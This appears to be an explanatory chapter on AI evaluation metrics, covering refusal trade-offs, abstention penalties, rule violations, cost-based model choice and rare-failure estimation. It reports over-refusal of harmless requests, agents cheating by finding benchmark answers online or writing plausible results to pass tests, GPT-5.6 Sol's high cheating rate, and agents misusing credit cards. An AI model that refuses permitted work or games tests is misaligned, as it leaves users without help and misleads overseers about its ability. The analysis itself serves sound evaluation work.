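An evaluation that measures only safety or only usefulness can give a perfect score to a system that fails on the other. If an evaluator counts only harmful answers, a system that refuses every request gets a perfect score even though it helps no one. Counting only refusals gives a perfect score to a system that answers every request, including requests for help committing crimes. Similarly, counting only wrong answers rewards a model that always says "I don't know", and counting only rule violations rewards an agent that does nothing.

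### Harmful requests and needless refusals

*Harmful compliance* means helping with a harmful request, and *over-refusal* means refusing a harmless one. A test needs both kinds of request, and someone should label them before seeing any replies. For each run, the tester should record:

- whether the request was harmful;
- whether the system refused, helped partly or helped fully;
- whether the reply contained anything disallowed;
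- whether the model or a separate filter made the decision.

Partial help needs its own category because a safe reply about a dangerous topic may explain the subject in general terms but leave out details that could cause harm.

Suppose a filter gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. If the tester saves the scores, they can calculate what the filter would have blocked at every threshold without running it again. Plotting the share of harmful requests blocked against the share of harmless ones blocked gives a *ROC curve*. Lowering the threshold blocks more of both, which makes the filter more cautious but no better at telling them apart. A better filter has a higher curve, because it blocks more harmful requests while blocking the same share of harmless ones.

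For example, suppose an assistant receives 1,000 harmful requests and 99,000 harmless ones, and its developer is choosing between two refusal policies.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 950 (95%) | 990 (99%) |
| Harmful requests answered | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 1,980 (2%) | 7,920 (8%) |

Q answers only a fifth as many harmful requests as P, but this amounts to just 40 more harmful requests stopped. Q also wrongly refuses 5,940 more harmless requests, or about 149 for each additional harmful one it stops. Overall accuracy doesn't help us choose between them, because a system that answered every request would score 99%, higher than both P (98.0%) and Q (92.1%).

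The cost of Q's extra caution depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If they make up a share $h$ of the total, the number of additional needless refusals for each additional harmful request stopped is

$$\frac{(8\%-2\%)\,(1-h)}{(99\%-95\%)\,h}=1.5\times\frac{1-h}{h}$$

| Share of requests that are harmful | Needless refusals per additional harmful request stopped |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,499 |
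| 1% | 149 |
| 10% | 13.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 |

If the developer thinks that answering one harmful request is as bad as refusing 100 harmless ones, P is better when 1% of requests are harmful, and Q is better when more than about 1.5% are. Using different policies for different users can therefore make sense. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

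The last row of the table shows the results that a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests would give. The developer can correct the proportions by reweighting. But benchmarks for over-refusal often consist of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and a system that refuses 8% of those might refuse far fewer ordinary requests.

### Evidence on refusals

Refusing a lot does not make a model safe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

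| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was close to zero (−0.03). Making a given model more cautious may still make it less useful. Some models are better than others at recognizing harmful requests, and those differences can hide the trade-off within each model. Qwen, for instance, did better than both Llama and Airavata on both measures, so these two columns give no reason to choose either of them over Qwen.

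The averages also hide differences between topics. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. The harmful-compliance figures are less certain than the refusal figures because the two language models that judged the replies often disagreed about what was unsafe.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 newer models on 141 protein-design questions. The questions come in groups of three that set the same task for a benign protein, a borderline one, and a *dual-use* one, which could also be used to cause harm. Models refused from 0.1% to 94.6% of the same prompts. The paper measures how well a model distinguished between the levels of risk using Youden's J, the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787,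 but was only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at catching dual-use prompts. Half of the 18 frontier models often hedged but still helped with dual-use prompts, which a count of refusals would miss.

A high J shows that a model's refusals follow the benchmark's risk levels, but the model may still refuse the wrong requests. The dual-use prompts are legitimate research questions, so refusing even those could be a mistake. J also gives equal weight to a percentage point of either error. In the example above, this gives P a J of 0.93 and Q a J of 0.91. When only 1% of requests are harmful, equal weighting treats one harmful answer as exactly as bad as 99 needless refusals.

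In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests safely more often than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was also more helpful with legitimate ones. This result is much easier to interpret than the choice between P and Q, because the improvement holds whatever the share of harmful requests and however bad each error is. But OpenAI again used difficult prompts and turned off its system-level safeguards. The comparison therefore leaves out any needless refusals that classifiers could add by blocking requests in the product.

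### Wrong answers and abstentions

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Under that rule, guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will tend to rank above an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is $p-(1-p)L$. Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero:

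$$p-(1-p)L>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always answer. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) included a penalty of 100 in its tests of frontier models, which sets the threshold at 99%.

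Suppose the customer-service company asks its agent 1,000 questions about refund policy. When the agent has to answer everything, it gets 800 right and 200 wrong. When it can abstain, it skips 200 questions and gets 720 right and 80 wrong. The first version has higher accuracy, 80% to 72%. But with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the first version scores $800-600=200$ points and the second scores $720-240=480$. The two versions tie at a penalty of two-thirds, where the confidence threshold is 40%, because the agent would have answered 40% of the skipped questions correctly.

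For each question, the tester should record the answer, whether the model abstained, its stated confidence, and the answer it gives when it isn't allowed to abstain. The tester can then raise the confidence threshold step by step and plot the error rate among the remaining answers against the share of questions answered, which produces a *risk-coverage curve*. If confidence is informative, the error rate falls as the model answers fewer questions. The size of the penalty determines which point on the curve is best. A model trained with one fixed penalty provides only one point on the curve, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes.

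### Whether models follow a stated threshold

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the threshold and penalty in the prompt, so that a single model can adapt to any values. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tried this on four frontier models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored worse than a model that always abstained.

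Moon then studied 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a 75% threshold, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The format of the instruction caused the increase, and the threshold had almost no effect. A tester who saw only the higher abstention rate might wrongly conclude that the models had become properly cautious.

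Without the extra instruction, a higher threshold slightly lowered the abstention rate. For one version, no consistent rule could produce the decisions on up to 40% of questions, such as declining to answer at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one. Larger models may well do better, since the four frontier models at least abstained more often at higher thresholds. Even so, a tester has to try several thresholds on the same questions to learn whether a model follows the threshold.

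Another option is to have software outside the model apply the threshold and withhold any answer whose confidence is too low. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers. But the confidence scores need calibration, which may not carry over to new questions. When Moon calibrated the scores on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than just adding the "I abstain" instruction.

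Poor instructions can also make an agent look worse than it is. Kapoor and colleagues found examples in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks with instructions not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information, because it wasn't sure it had enough. The scaffold's instructions for abstaining also conflicted with the benchmark's, so some models submitted an explanation of why they were abstaining, and the benchmark marked it wrong. A separate field for abstentions would prevent this.

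More seriously, web-agent benchmarks give a score of zero to both an agent that abstains and one that leaks a user's credit card details. Kapoor and colleagues also found agents using the wrong credit card to book flights. A single penalty $L$ for every error would at least separate abstentions from errors, but the penalty for leaking a card number would still be the same as for misspelling a name.

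### Task success and rule violations

An agent can also complete a task by breaking a rule. If the customer-service agent issues a correct refund without verifying the customer's identity, a tester who checks only the refund will count the run as a success. The tester should record whether each run succeeded, which rules the agent broke, how serious each violation was, and whether the success depended on that violation.

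Separate averages for safety and usefulness don't show how often an agent succeeds without breaking a rule. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and breaks a rule on 10%, the share of runs that succeed without a violation is between 80% and 90%. It is 90% if all the violations happen on failed runs and 80% if they all happen on successful ones. In practice, violations occur on both failed and successful runs. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, the final answer violated an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks. In other runs, agents found the benchmark's answers online or wrote in plausible results to pass the tests.

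The severity of violations matters too. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues kept out of their overall reliability average is

$$1-P(\text{violation})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks. Most companies would care a great deal about that difference, so they should look at the counts for each level of severity. An agent that does nothing gets a perfect 1, which is why the score also needs to appear next to the success rate.

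To draw a curve for this pair, the company could have a monitor score each action for risk and block those above a threshold, then plot the share of tasks completed without a violation against the share with a violation. It would need new runs at each threshold, instead of the single set of logs that was enough for the refusal filter, because the agent might respond to a blocked refund by asking a human for approval, giving up or trying something worse.

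### How cheating changed one model's score

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, showed how much the treatment of violations can matter in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent scaffold.

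| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure best measures how often the model completes a task within the rules. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate that ability, because finding the expected answer in a test environment is little help with a real task that has no such answer to find.

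Discarding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the time horizon, which is why the interval is so wide. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success in all three estimates.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also thinks the cheating rate can depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so the rate might be quite different for a company that gives Sol other instructions.

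## Choosing between systems on several metrics

A company that has measured success, cost and rule violations on the same runs still has to choose a system, and the metrics will often disagree. It can decide in this order:

1. Remove every *dominated* system, meaning every system that is not on the Pareto frontier.
2. Reject any system that misses a minimum requirement.
3. Decide how much of one metric is worth giving up for another, and pick the best remaining system on those terms.

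The first step requires no judgment about which metrics matter more, so it should come before any debate about values. But it is only safe if the list of metrics is complete. In the customer-service example, A dominates B on overall success and cost, with 89.2% success at \$0.115 a request against 88.5% at \$0.141. If the company dropped B on that basis and then required 60% success on disputed requests, it would have no system left, because A resolves only 40% of them. With success on disputed requests as a third metric, neither system dominates the other. The first step should therefore include every metric that has a minimum requirement or matters in its own right.

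Sampling error also affects the second step, because the whole confidence interval has to be above the minimum, as with a threshold claim in a safety case. With 300 disputed requests, the interval for B's success rate is 64.8% to 75.2%. B meets a minimum of 60%, but if the minimum were 70%, the company would have to test more disputed requests.

### Hard limits, weighted scores and net benefit

A *hard limit* rules out any system that fails to meet a set threshold. Companies need hard limits for failures they wouldn't accept for any amount of money, such as showing one customer's records to another, because they then don't have to put a price on those failures. But a limit doesn't account for what the company gives up by enforcing it. Suppose a failed dispute costs the company \$40 and any other failure costs \$4. B then saves 51 cents a request on failures compared with A, but a 12-cent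 cap on running costs would rule B out, even though it costs only 2.6 cents more to run.

A *weighted score* puts every metric on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. It can include qualities that have no obvious price, such as politeness, and it makes people state their priorities. However, the effect of the weights depends on the scale, which often depends on which systems are in the test. Suppose the company scores the best system on each metric 1 and the worst 0, with a weight of 0.6 on disputed success and 0.4 on cost. B wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the company then adds a system C, which costs as much as B and resolves only 10% of disputes, A's 40% is halfway between the worst and the best. A's score rises to 0.7 and A wins, although neither A nor B has changed. A weighted score can also let good results on one metric hide a severe fault on another, which is why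 Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their reliability average.

*Net benefit* is a weighted score whose weights are prices. In its simplest form it is

$$vY-C$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $C$ is the cost of the run, and $v$ is the value of a success. If each failure costs $v$ dollars to put right, the total cost of a request is $C+v(1-Y)$, so the system with the highest net benefit is also the one with the lowest total cost. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add prices for delays and for declining to answer. They suggest that an error in a hospital's medical notes might cost over \$100 and a minute's delay only \$1, while a shopping site might lose \$1 from a bad search result but also lose customers with every tenth of a second. The two could reasonably choose different models from the same test results.

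Prices are useful because people can check them against invoices, wages and refunds, and because adding a useless system to the test doesn't change them. The main objection is that the price of a serious failure may be unknown, or may leave out the people the failure harms. Zellinger and Thomson put the price of a wrong medical diagnosis at about \$1,000, but their calculation gives \$333. They multiply a typical malpractice payment of \$500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500. This leaves out harm to patients who never sue.

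### The switching point

Suppose the company can maintain only one system and sets its minimum for disputed requests at 30%, which both systems clear. If every failure costs \$4 in human handling, the total costs per request are

$$\text{A: }\$0.115+0.108\times\$4=\$0.547\qquad\text{B: }\$0.141+0.115\times\$4=\$0.601$$

A is cheaper by 5.4 cents. But a customer who loses a dispute might reverse the charge or leave. If each failed disputed request costs \$40 and other failures still cost \$4, then

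$$\text{A: }\$0.115+0.078\times\$4+0.030\times\$40=\$1.627$$

$$\text{B: }\$0.141+0.100\times\$4+0.015\times\$40=\$1.141$$

and B is cheaper by 48.6 cents. (Sending simple requests to A and the rest to B would beat both, at \$0.412 and \$0.952, if the company could sort requests without error.)

To find where the choice switches, let $d$ be the cost of a failed disputed request and set the totals equal:

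$$0.427+0.030\,d=0.541+0.015\,d\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=\frac{0.114}{0.015}=\$7.60$$

The company should choose A if a failed dispute costs less than \$7.60 and B if it costs more. Reporting this threshold is more useful than reporting a result for one assumed cost, because people don't have to agree on the cost. If the finance department thinks a failed dispute costs \$15 and the legal department thinks \$60, both should choose B. Only someone who puts the cost near \$7.60 needs a more careful estimate.

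The price of ordinary failures is also uncertain. If they cost $f$ dollars each, the switching point becomes $\$1.73+1.47f$, or about \$16.40 when an ordinary failure costs \$10. Zellinger and Thomson likewise recommend calculating the best model over a range of prices, and observe that the same model is often best across much of the range.

Zellinger and Thomson used this method to compare reasoning models with cheaper models on difficult mathematics problems. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question, but they were better value once an error cost more than \$0.20, according to the paper's graph, or \$0.01, according to its abstract. They conclude that companies automating meaningful human work should usually choose the most powerful model, because mistakes cost far more than computing. The customer-service example partly supports this advice, since failures cost much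 more than the 2.6-cent difference between A and B. But the advice doesn't settle the choice, because A is better at simple requests and B is better at the rest.

### Net benefit in health economics

Health economists faced the same problem with treatments that differ in both cost and effect. They used to report the ratio of extra cost to extra health. Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, argued that confidence intervals for such ratios are inappropriate in many situations and proposed using net benefit instead.

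Andrew Willan explains one fault of ratios in a chapter of *Statistical Methods for Cost-Effectiveness Research* (Briggs, 2003). Suppose one new treatment adds two years of life and saves \$2,000 compared with the standard treatment, and another adds four years and saves \$4,000. The second is better, but both have a ratio of −\$1,000 per year of life gained. Net benefit ranks them correctly whatever positive value we place on a year of life.

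Willan also plots net benefit against the value placed on health, which shows the value at which the preferred option changes and the uncertainty around it. In a trial of 600 patients at risk of cardiac arrest, an implanted defibrillator was worth its cost if a year of life was worth more than about 188,500 Canadian dollars. The 95% interval for this threshold started at \$77,000 and had no upper limit. A health service that valued a year at \$50,000 could therefore reject the device with some confidence, while one that valued it at \$250,000 would have a favorable estimate but not firm evidence.

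He raises an objection to using one value for both gains and losses, because people often want more compensation for losing something than they would have paid to get it. This could matter to a company that already uses A, because switching to B would make service worse for customers with simple requests. If the company valued each lost success on a simple request at \$8 instead of \$4, the switching point would rise from \$7.60 to \$18.80. In another chapter, Ben van Hout replies that the two values should be equal if the aim is economic efficiency.

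### Why uncertainty needs paired records

The variance of net benefit depends on how success and cost vary together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(vY-C)=v^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\mathrm{Var}(C)-2v\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,C)$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,C)$, is positive if expensive runs tend to succeed and negative if they tend to fail. A tester can't calculate it from separate averages for success and cost. For system A it is negative, because disputed requests cost the most and fail the most. If each request costs the average for its type and a success is worth \$0.50, leaving out the covariance makes the standard error 16% too small. At \$4 a success, the standard error is only 4% too small, because variation in success then contributes far more to it than variation in cost.

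Comparing two systems involves a second kind of pairing. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are their net benefits on the same request, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(N_A-N_B)=\mathrm{Var}(N_A)+\mathrm{Var}(N_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(N_A,N_B)$$

Systems often do poorly on the same requests, which makes the covariance between their scores positive and the comparison more precise. Medical trials usually can't benefit from this, because each patient receives one treatment. Someone testing AI systems can give both systems the same request, provided the first run doesn't affect the second.

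### The paired bootstrap

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the original one. To preserve both kinds of pairing, the company should draw whole tasks:

1. Make one record for each request, containing its type and every system's outcomes, costs and rule violations, including any repeated runs.
2. Draw 300 records of each type at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. If several requests concern the same lost shipment, draw them as a group.
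3. Weight the types by their shares in deployment and calculate each system's net benefit at every value under consideration.
4. Note which system wins at each value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times and report the share of wins for each system at each value.

Health economists call a graph of these shares an *acceptability curve*. The following table gives approximate results for the customer-service test, calculated from the variance formula. The calculation ignores variation in running costs within each type and assumes that other failures cost \$4 throughout. The last two columns differ in whether A and B tend to fail on the same requests.

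| Cost of a failed dispute | A: total cost | B: total cost | Chance B is better, unrelated failures | Chance B is better, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$4 | \$0.547 | \$0.601 | 21% | 13% |
| \$7.60 | \$0.655 | \$0.655 | 50% | 50% |
| \$10 | \$0.727 | \$0.691 | 70% | 77% |
| \$15 | \$0.877 | \$0.766 | 94% | 98% |
| \$40 | \$1.627 | \$1.141 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At \$40, the company can choose B without further testing. At \$4, A is probably better, but the evidence is much weaker. The 95% interval for the switching point runs from zero to about \$17 if failures are unrelated, and from \$1.40 to \$14.30 if the correlation is 0.5. Running another 900 requests on both systems would cost about \$500 plus grading, which is small compared with the \$54,000 a month at stake if the systems differ by 5.4 cents a request.

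The share of bootstrap samples in which a system wins is not strictly the probability that it is better. Briggs's introduction describes Daniel Heitjan's argument that only a Bayesian analysis, which updates a prior belief with data, can provide that probability. With several hundred tasks and a weak prior, the two numbers will usually be close. Van Hout reports that bootstrapping 11 or 12 medical trials never gave a different result from assuming that average costs and effects are normally distributed. The normal formula may therefore be enough for a large test, but the bootstrap is safer if a few runs account for much of the cost.

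### The best of many noisy systems

When a company tests many systems and picks the one with the highest score, that score is probably higher than the system's true performance. Suppose ten systems each have a true success rate of 85%, and the company tests each on a separate random sample of 400 requests. The highest of the ten scores will average 87.7%, purely by luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

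*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much luck inflates the top score on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, which had results for 173 models on 500 software tasks, two models tied for first place with 79.2%. The paper estimates that luck added 0.9 points, which gives a corrected score of 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

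Selection can mislead even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by one standard error of the test. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. If the developer adopts it only in those cases, the measured effect will exceed the true effect by 1.53 standard errors on average.

Xu and colleagues studied rankings on a single score, but the same reasoning applies to Pareto frontiers. Suppose the ten equally good systems all have different prices. Only the cheapest belongs on the frontier, but a more expensive system also joins it if it outscores all the cheaper ones by chance. The expected number on the frontier is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{10}\approx2.9$. A reader would see a plausible trade-off between accuracy and cost where none exists. This may help explain why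 Srinivasan and Menzies could not rule out chance for most of the gains they examined.

The simplest remedy is to split the tasks, choose the system or draw the frontier using one half, and report scores from the other. This leaves fewer tasks for each purpose. Xu and colleagues instead repeatedly resample the tasks, using the same sample for every model. For SWE-bench Verified, they draw 268 of the 500 tasks with replacement, because an ordinary bootstrap with 500 draws can be inaccurate when the leading models are nearly tied. They find the winner in each sample and subtract its full-test score from its score in the sample. They average this excess over 5,000 samples and multiply it by $\sqrt{268/500}$ to adjust for the smaller sample size. When they checked the method by splitting the tasks, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

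The company could redraw the frontier in every resample and report how often each system appears on it. If a system appears in only 30% of resamples, its place on the frontier is a weak reason to pay more for it.

The winner's curse doesn't always require a correction. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes several questions, including which option is best, how good the chosen one really is, and how much it improves on the current one. If the company has to pick one of ten equally well-tested systems, the top scorer is still a reasonable choice, but it needs a corrected estimate to know whether the gain over its existing system would pay for the switch.

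### Weights chosen after the results

Someone could favor A by reporting the comparison only at \$4 per failed dispute, or favor B by reporting it only at \$40, and either calculation would be correct. The company should therefore set the minimum requirements and the range of costs per failed dispute before seeing any scores, and publish the results for the whole range, including the switching point. If it later learns more about the cost of failures, it can add a value and say when it did so.

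*DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) applies this rule to small tests of coding agents. The method sets the tasks, their weights and the assumed prices before the first comparison and keeps them fixed while the developer revises the agent. In a case study with GPT-5.6 Luna, Conn adopted a version that cost 58.1% less than the first one (p = 0.008). It also scored higher, at 42.4% against 36.5%, but this difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.326). A combined score would have hidden that the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better work, but Conn reports the two results separately.

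Fixing the weights doesn't remove the winner's curse. Conn developed the agent over 13 evaluations on the same small set of tasks, so some of the adopted version's measured advantage may come from luck or from changes that suit only those tasks. A final test on new tasks would help distinguish these from a real improvement.

### Averaging costs over unlike tasks

One kind of task can dominate an average cost. In the tournament that *Schedule, Rank, Profile* describes, poker made up 20.4% of matches but 72.5% of spending, because each poker match lasted 100 hands. A plain average would have mostly measured each model's cost at poker.

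Its remedy is to compare costs within each game first. If $C_{m,g}$ is model $m$'s cost in game $g$ and $\bar C_g$ is the average over all models in that game, then the model's relative cost over $G$ games is

$$I_m=\left(\prod_{g=1}^{G}\frac{C_{m,g}}{\bar C_g}\right)^{1/G}$$

The index is a geometric mean in which every game counts equally. A model with an index of 2 is about twice as expensive as average. Doubling the number of poker hands would double both $C_{m,g}$ and $\bar C_g$ for poker, leaving the index unchanged. But the averages depend on which models are in the pool, so adding models can change the index and sometimes the frontier. The tournament's organizers reduce this problem by keeping the averages from the first release.

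By this method, A is about 15% cheaper than B across the three request types, compared with 18% for the real mix of requests. The company should use the 18% figure because it reflects what the company will pay. The geometric mean is better suited to a public leaderboard, whose readers have different mixes of tasks. In both cases, the evaluator should publish the cost for each type of task so readers can apply their own weights.

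## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the customer-service company chooses B and then wants to know how often B will show one customer's records to another. If this happens in one request in 100,000, the 900-request test had a 99% chance of missing it, but the company should expect about ten such leaks a month.

### What a clean test shows

When every run succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester were certain. To get a sensible limit, the tester can ask how high the failure rate $p$ could be before a clean test became surprising. The chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

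$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.1%. That is good enough for many purposes, but a 0.1% failure rate would still mean 1,000 failures in a million requests. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million clean runs. Running them on B would cost about \$423,000, excluding grading, and three million requests is three months of the company's traffic.

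A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing such a test. If B's true failure rate were one in two million, it would still have a 78% chance of failing at least once in three million runs. To have an 80% chance of no failures, its rate would have to be about one in 13 million. If one run fails, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the company would need about 4.7 million runs in total.

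Repeating the same requests doesn't help much. If the company runs 300 requests ten times each, and each request either always or never causes a leak, then the 3,000 clean runs give no more evidence than 300 would, and the upper bound on the leak rate is still 1%.

Engineers of safety-critical systems have faced this problem for decades. Navaie cites commercial aviation, where the design target for catastrophic failures is a probability below one in a billion per flight-hour. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or 340 years of continuous flight for a thousand aircraft. Navaie notes, citing Littlewood and Strigini (1993) among others, that certifiers of avionics and medical devices want evidence that specific failures will stay below acceptable rates, and don't rely on good average performance. Navaie doesn't propose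 the one-in-a-billion figure as a target for AI, because AI alignment lacks the records of past failures and the stable conditions that would make such a number meaningful.

To support a claim that its self-driving cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a developer would likewise need them to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take six years to cover that distance, and the developer would probably change the software many times before then.

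### The chance of at least one failure

*Aggregate risk* is the probability that a behavior occurs at least once over a stated number of uses. If every request has the same failure probability $p$ and requests are independent, the aggregate risk over $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a failure rate of one in a million, a million requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the same numbers and correctly say that a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average. But they approximate the chance of at least one harmful output a day as 100%, which is too high. About 37% of days would have no failures, 37% would have one and 26% would have more.

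A lower failure rate mostly delays failures. At one failure in ten million requests, the company would have a 9.5% chance of a failure in any given month and a 70% chance within a year. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that events developers never observed are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used.

Failures that occur together change this calculation. If a fault always leaks ten customers' records at once and the average is still one leaked record per million requests, the chance of any leak in a month is about 10%, but each incident is ten times as large.

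### Elicitation probabilities

Counting failures treats all clean runs the same, even though some come much closer to failing than others. An input that got a safe reply once might get a harmful one on the next attempt. The *elicitation probability* of an input is the probability that a sampled reply to it shows a specified behavior.

Angell and colleagues showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one reply per question. They asked five open-weight models 313 harmful questions, without wording them to get around the models' training. They first collected the reply each model generates when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 replies to each question.

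| Model | Questions with a harmful single reply | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on single replies but differ by ten points after repeated sampling.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used elicitation probabilities to predict failures that hadn't yet occurred. They define three measures of risk for $n$ inputs with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$:

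- *Worst-query risk* is the highest of these probabilities. It estimates how reliably the most dangerous input in deployment would produce the behavior.
- *Behavior frequency* is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk, when inputs differ, is $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$, the chance that at least one input produces the behavior if the model replies once to each.

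All three depend heavily on the few most dangerous inputs, which a small test probably won't contain. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how high the top elicitation probabilities will rise as the number of inputs grows.

### Extending the line

Their method has five steps:

1. Draw $m$ test inputs from the same distribution as the deployment inputs, and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
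2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. A higher score means a higher probability.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 score, the second highest as two in 1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of inputs that score above $\psi$.
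5. Extend the line to the score that one input in $n$ should exceed, $\psi_n=-(\log n+b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability with $p=e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the highest and lowest values in samples. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the highest values in large samples approaches one of three families. In one, the Gumbel family, $\log S$ is close to a straight line in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to this family. They argue for this partly by analogy with the regular way that language models improve with longer training, so the assumption needs testing.

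This example uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, two points instead of a fit to ten. Suppose the top score is −1.5 in a test with 100 inputs and −1.0 in a test with 1,000. The score rises by 0.5 each time the number of inputs grows tenfold, so the forecast is −0.5 for 10,000 inputs and 0 for 100,000.

| Number of inputs | Top score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
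| 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | −0.5 (forecast) | 19% |
| 100,000 | 0 (forecast) | 37% |

The prediction in the last row is that the most dangerous of 100,000 inputs will produce the behavior on 37% of attempts. This is very different from a 37% failure rate across all inputs, since only about one in 100,000 would be that dangerous.

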